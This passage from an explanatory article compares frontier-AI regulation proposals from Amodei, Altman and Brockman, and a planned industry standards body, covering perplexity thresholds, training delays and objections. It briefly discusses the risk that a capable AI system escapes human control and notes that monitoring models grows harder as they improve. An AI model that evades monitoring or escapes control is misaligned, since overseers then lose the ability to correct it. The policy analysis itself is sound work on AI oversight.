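The risk assessment at the start of training would revive the main idea of California's vetoed SB 1047. A power to block training would be a larger change, because none of the four legal regimes in Europe and the United States requires a regulator to approve a plan before training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wanted federal law mainly to set a minimum, leaving states free to be stricter in most areas. Amodei also thought that complying with the law should not protect a company from liability if it failed to take reasonable care.

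An earlier draft bill from Anthropic was much weaker. According to Tech Trenches, the draft leaked in October and would have let only the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Officials could hardly have shown this before a model was trained, because a model that does not exist yet poses no imminent danger. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. An Anthropic employee later said the company would revise that part.

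Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay. They want common standards to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. Before a model passes a set threshold, its developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing.

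To set the thresholds, OpenAI favors perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the N correct tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ... + ln p_N) / N).

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. At the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because it has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable.

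Perplexity suits a rule that applies before training, because a company can estimate it from smaller runs. It is another way of expressing prediction error, which developers already extrapolate this way. The number of hacking tasks a model will solve is much harder to forecast.

In a third plan, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to form a standards body together by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI had earlier argued for international standards that define what counts as good evidence and how strict safeguards should be. This body could write the common tests that the other proposals need, but competitors would be writing the rules for themselves.

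| Proposal | Before training | What triggers a limit | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Risk assessment | Unacceptable risk, or ability without matching safeguards; a fixed wait for much more capable models | Government authorities |
| Altman and Brockman | Evidence of safeguards if the model is about to pass a threshold | Perplexity and other evaluations | Left open |
| Planned standards body | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |

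### Objections to the proposals

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a whole article, with a total error of 2,600 in the units of the formula. If one company divides the article into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their perplexities are 7.4 and 5.1, so the second model looks better even though both predict the article equally well.

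A standards body could fix this by dividing the error by the number of characters and using the same secret texts for everyone. Perplexity also misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, a weakness that Pachocki admitted and that would be harder to fix. Effective compute has the same problem. A perplexity threshold could therefore govern the start of a pretraining run, but RL runs would need thresholds based on what the model can do. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time to encourage a common measure, but the figures come from its internal code, so nobody else can verify them.

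Others fear that strict rules would protect the companies that already lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a cofounder of the start-up Argil, who argued that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut others out. Tech Trenches added that a company trying to reach the frontier would need the same tests and evaluators but have far less money to pay for them.

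This is a serious objection to fixed costs, and a law could reduce them by paying for the first government tests of a smaller company's models. It applies less to the waiting period. Under Amodei's proposal, a company whose new model speeds up its research by 10% would lose five to eight days, while a leading company whose model doubles its research speed would lose 30 to 45 days. The wait would also restrict only research on future models, so a small company could still sell its product in the meantime.

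Some rivals may not slow down. Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. A law would bind Google but not developers in China, and Amodei estimated that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of them. Neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed ready to cooperate in September. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump responded to Amodei's first essay with "whoever wins AI wins", while China dismissed the call to slow down as a "Cold War playbook".

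According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei replied that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Considering only the waiting period, his argument holds for now. If each new model speeds up research by 26%, three generations of 60- to 90-day waits would cause a total delay of five to eight weeks. If each model doubled the speed, the delay would be 13 to 19 weeks, a large part of a six-month lead. The objection therefore becomes stronger at the same time as self-improvement becomes more dangerous, and by then an agreement with China would be much more valuable.

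Le Pogam also complained that Amodei said much about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Part of Amodei's answer is that the authorities would have to follow a clear process before blocking a model. Requiring a judge's approval and a published explanation would make abuse even harder. But an agency can also fail by doing too little. The Trump administration had encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and officials who share that view might never use a power to block training.

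Companies could also comply with the wording of a law without reducing the danger. thezvi doubted that anyone could specify a risk assessment well enough to stop a determined company from manipulating it, and pointed out that Anthropic had written one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another as its own policy. An agency could make manipulation harder by requiring each assessment to include a forecast, made before training, of the model's test scores. If a company repeatedly predicted scores of 40 and its models scored 60, the agency could demand a larger safety buffer before the next training run.
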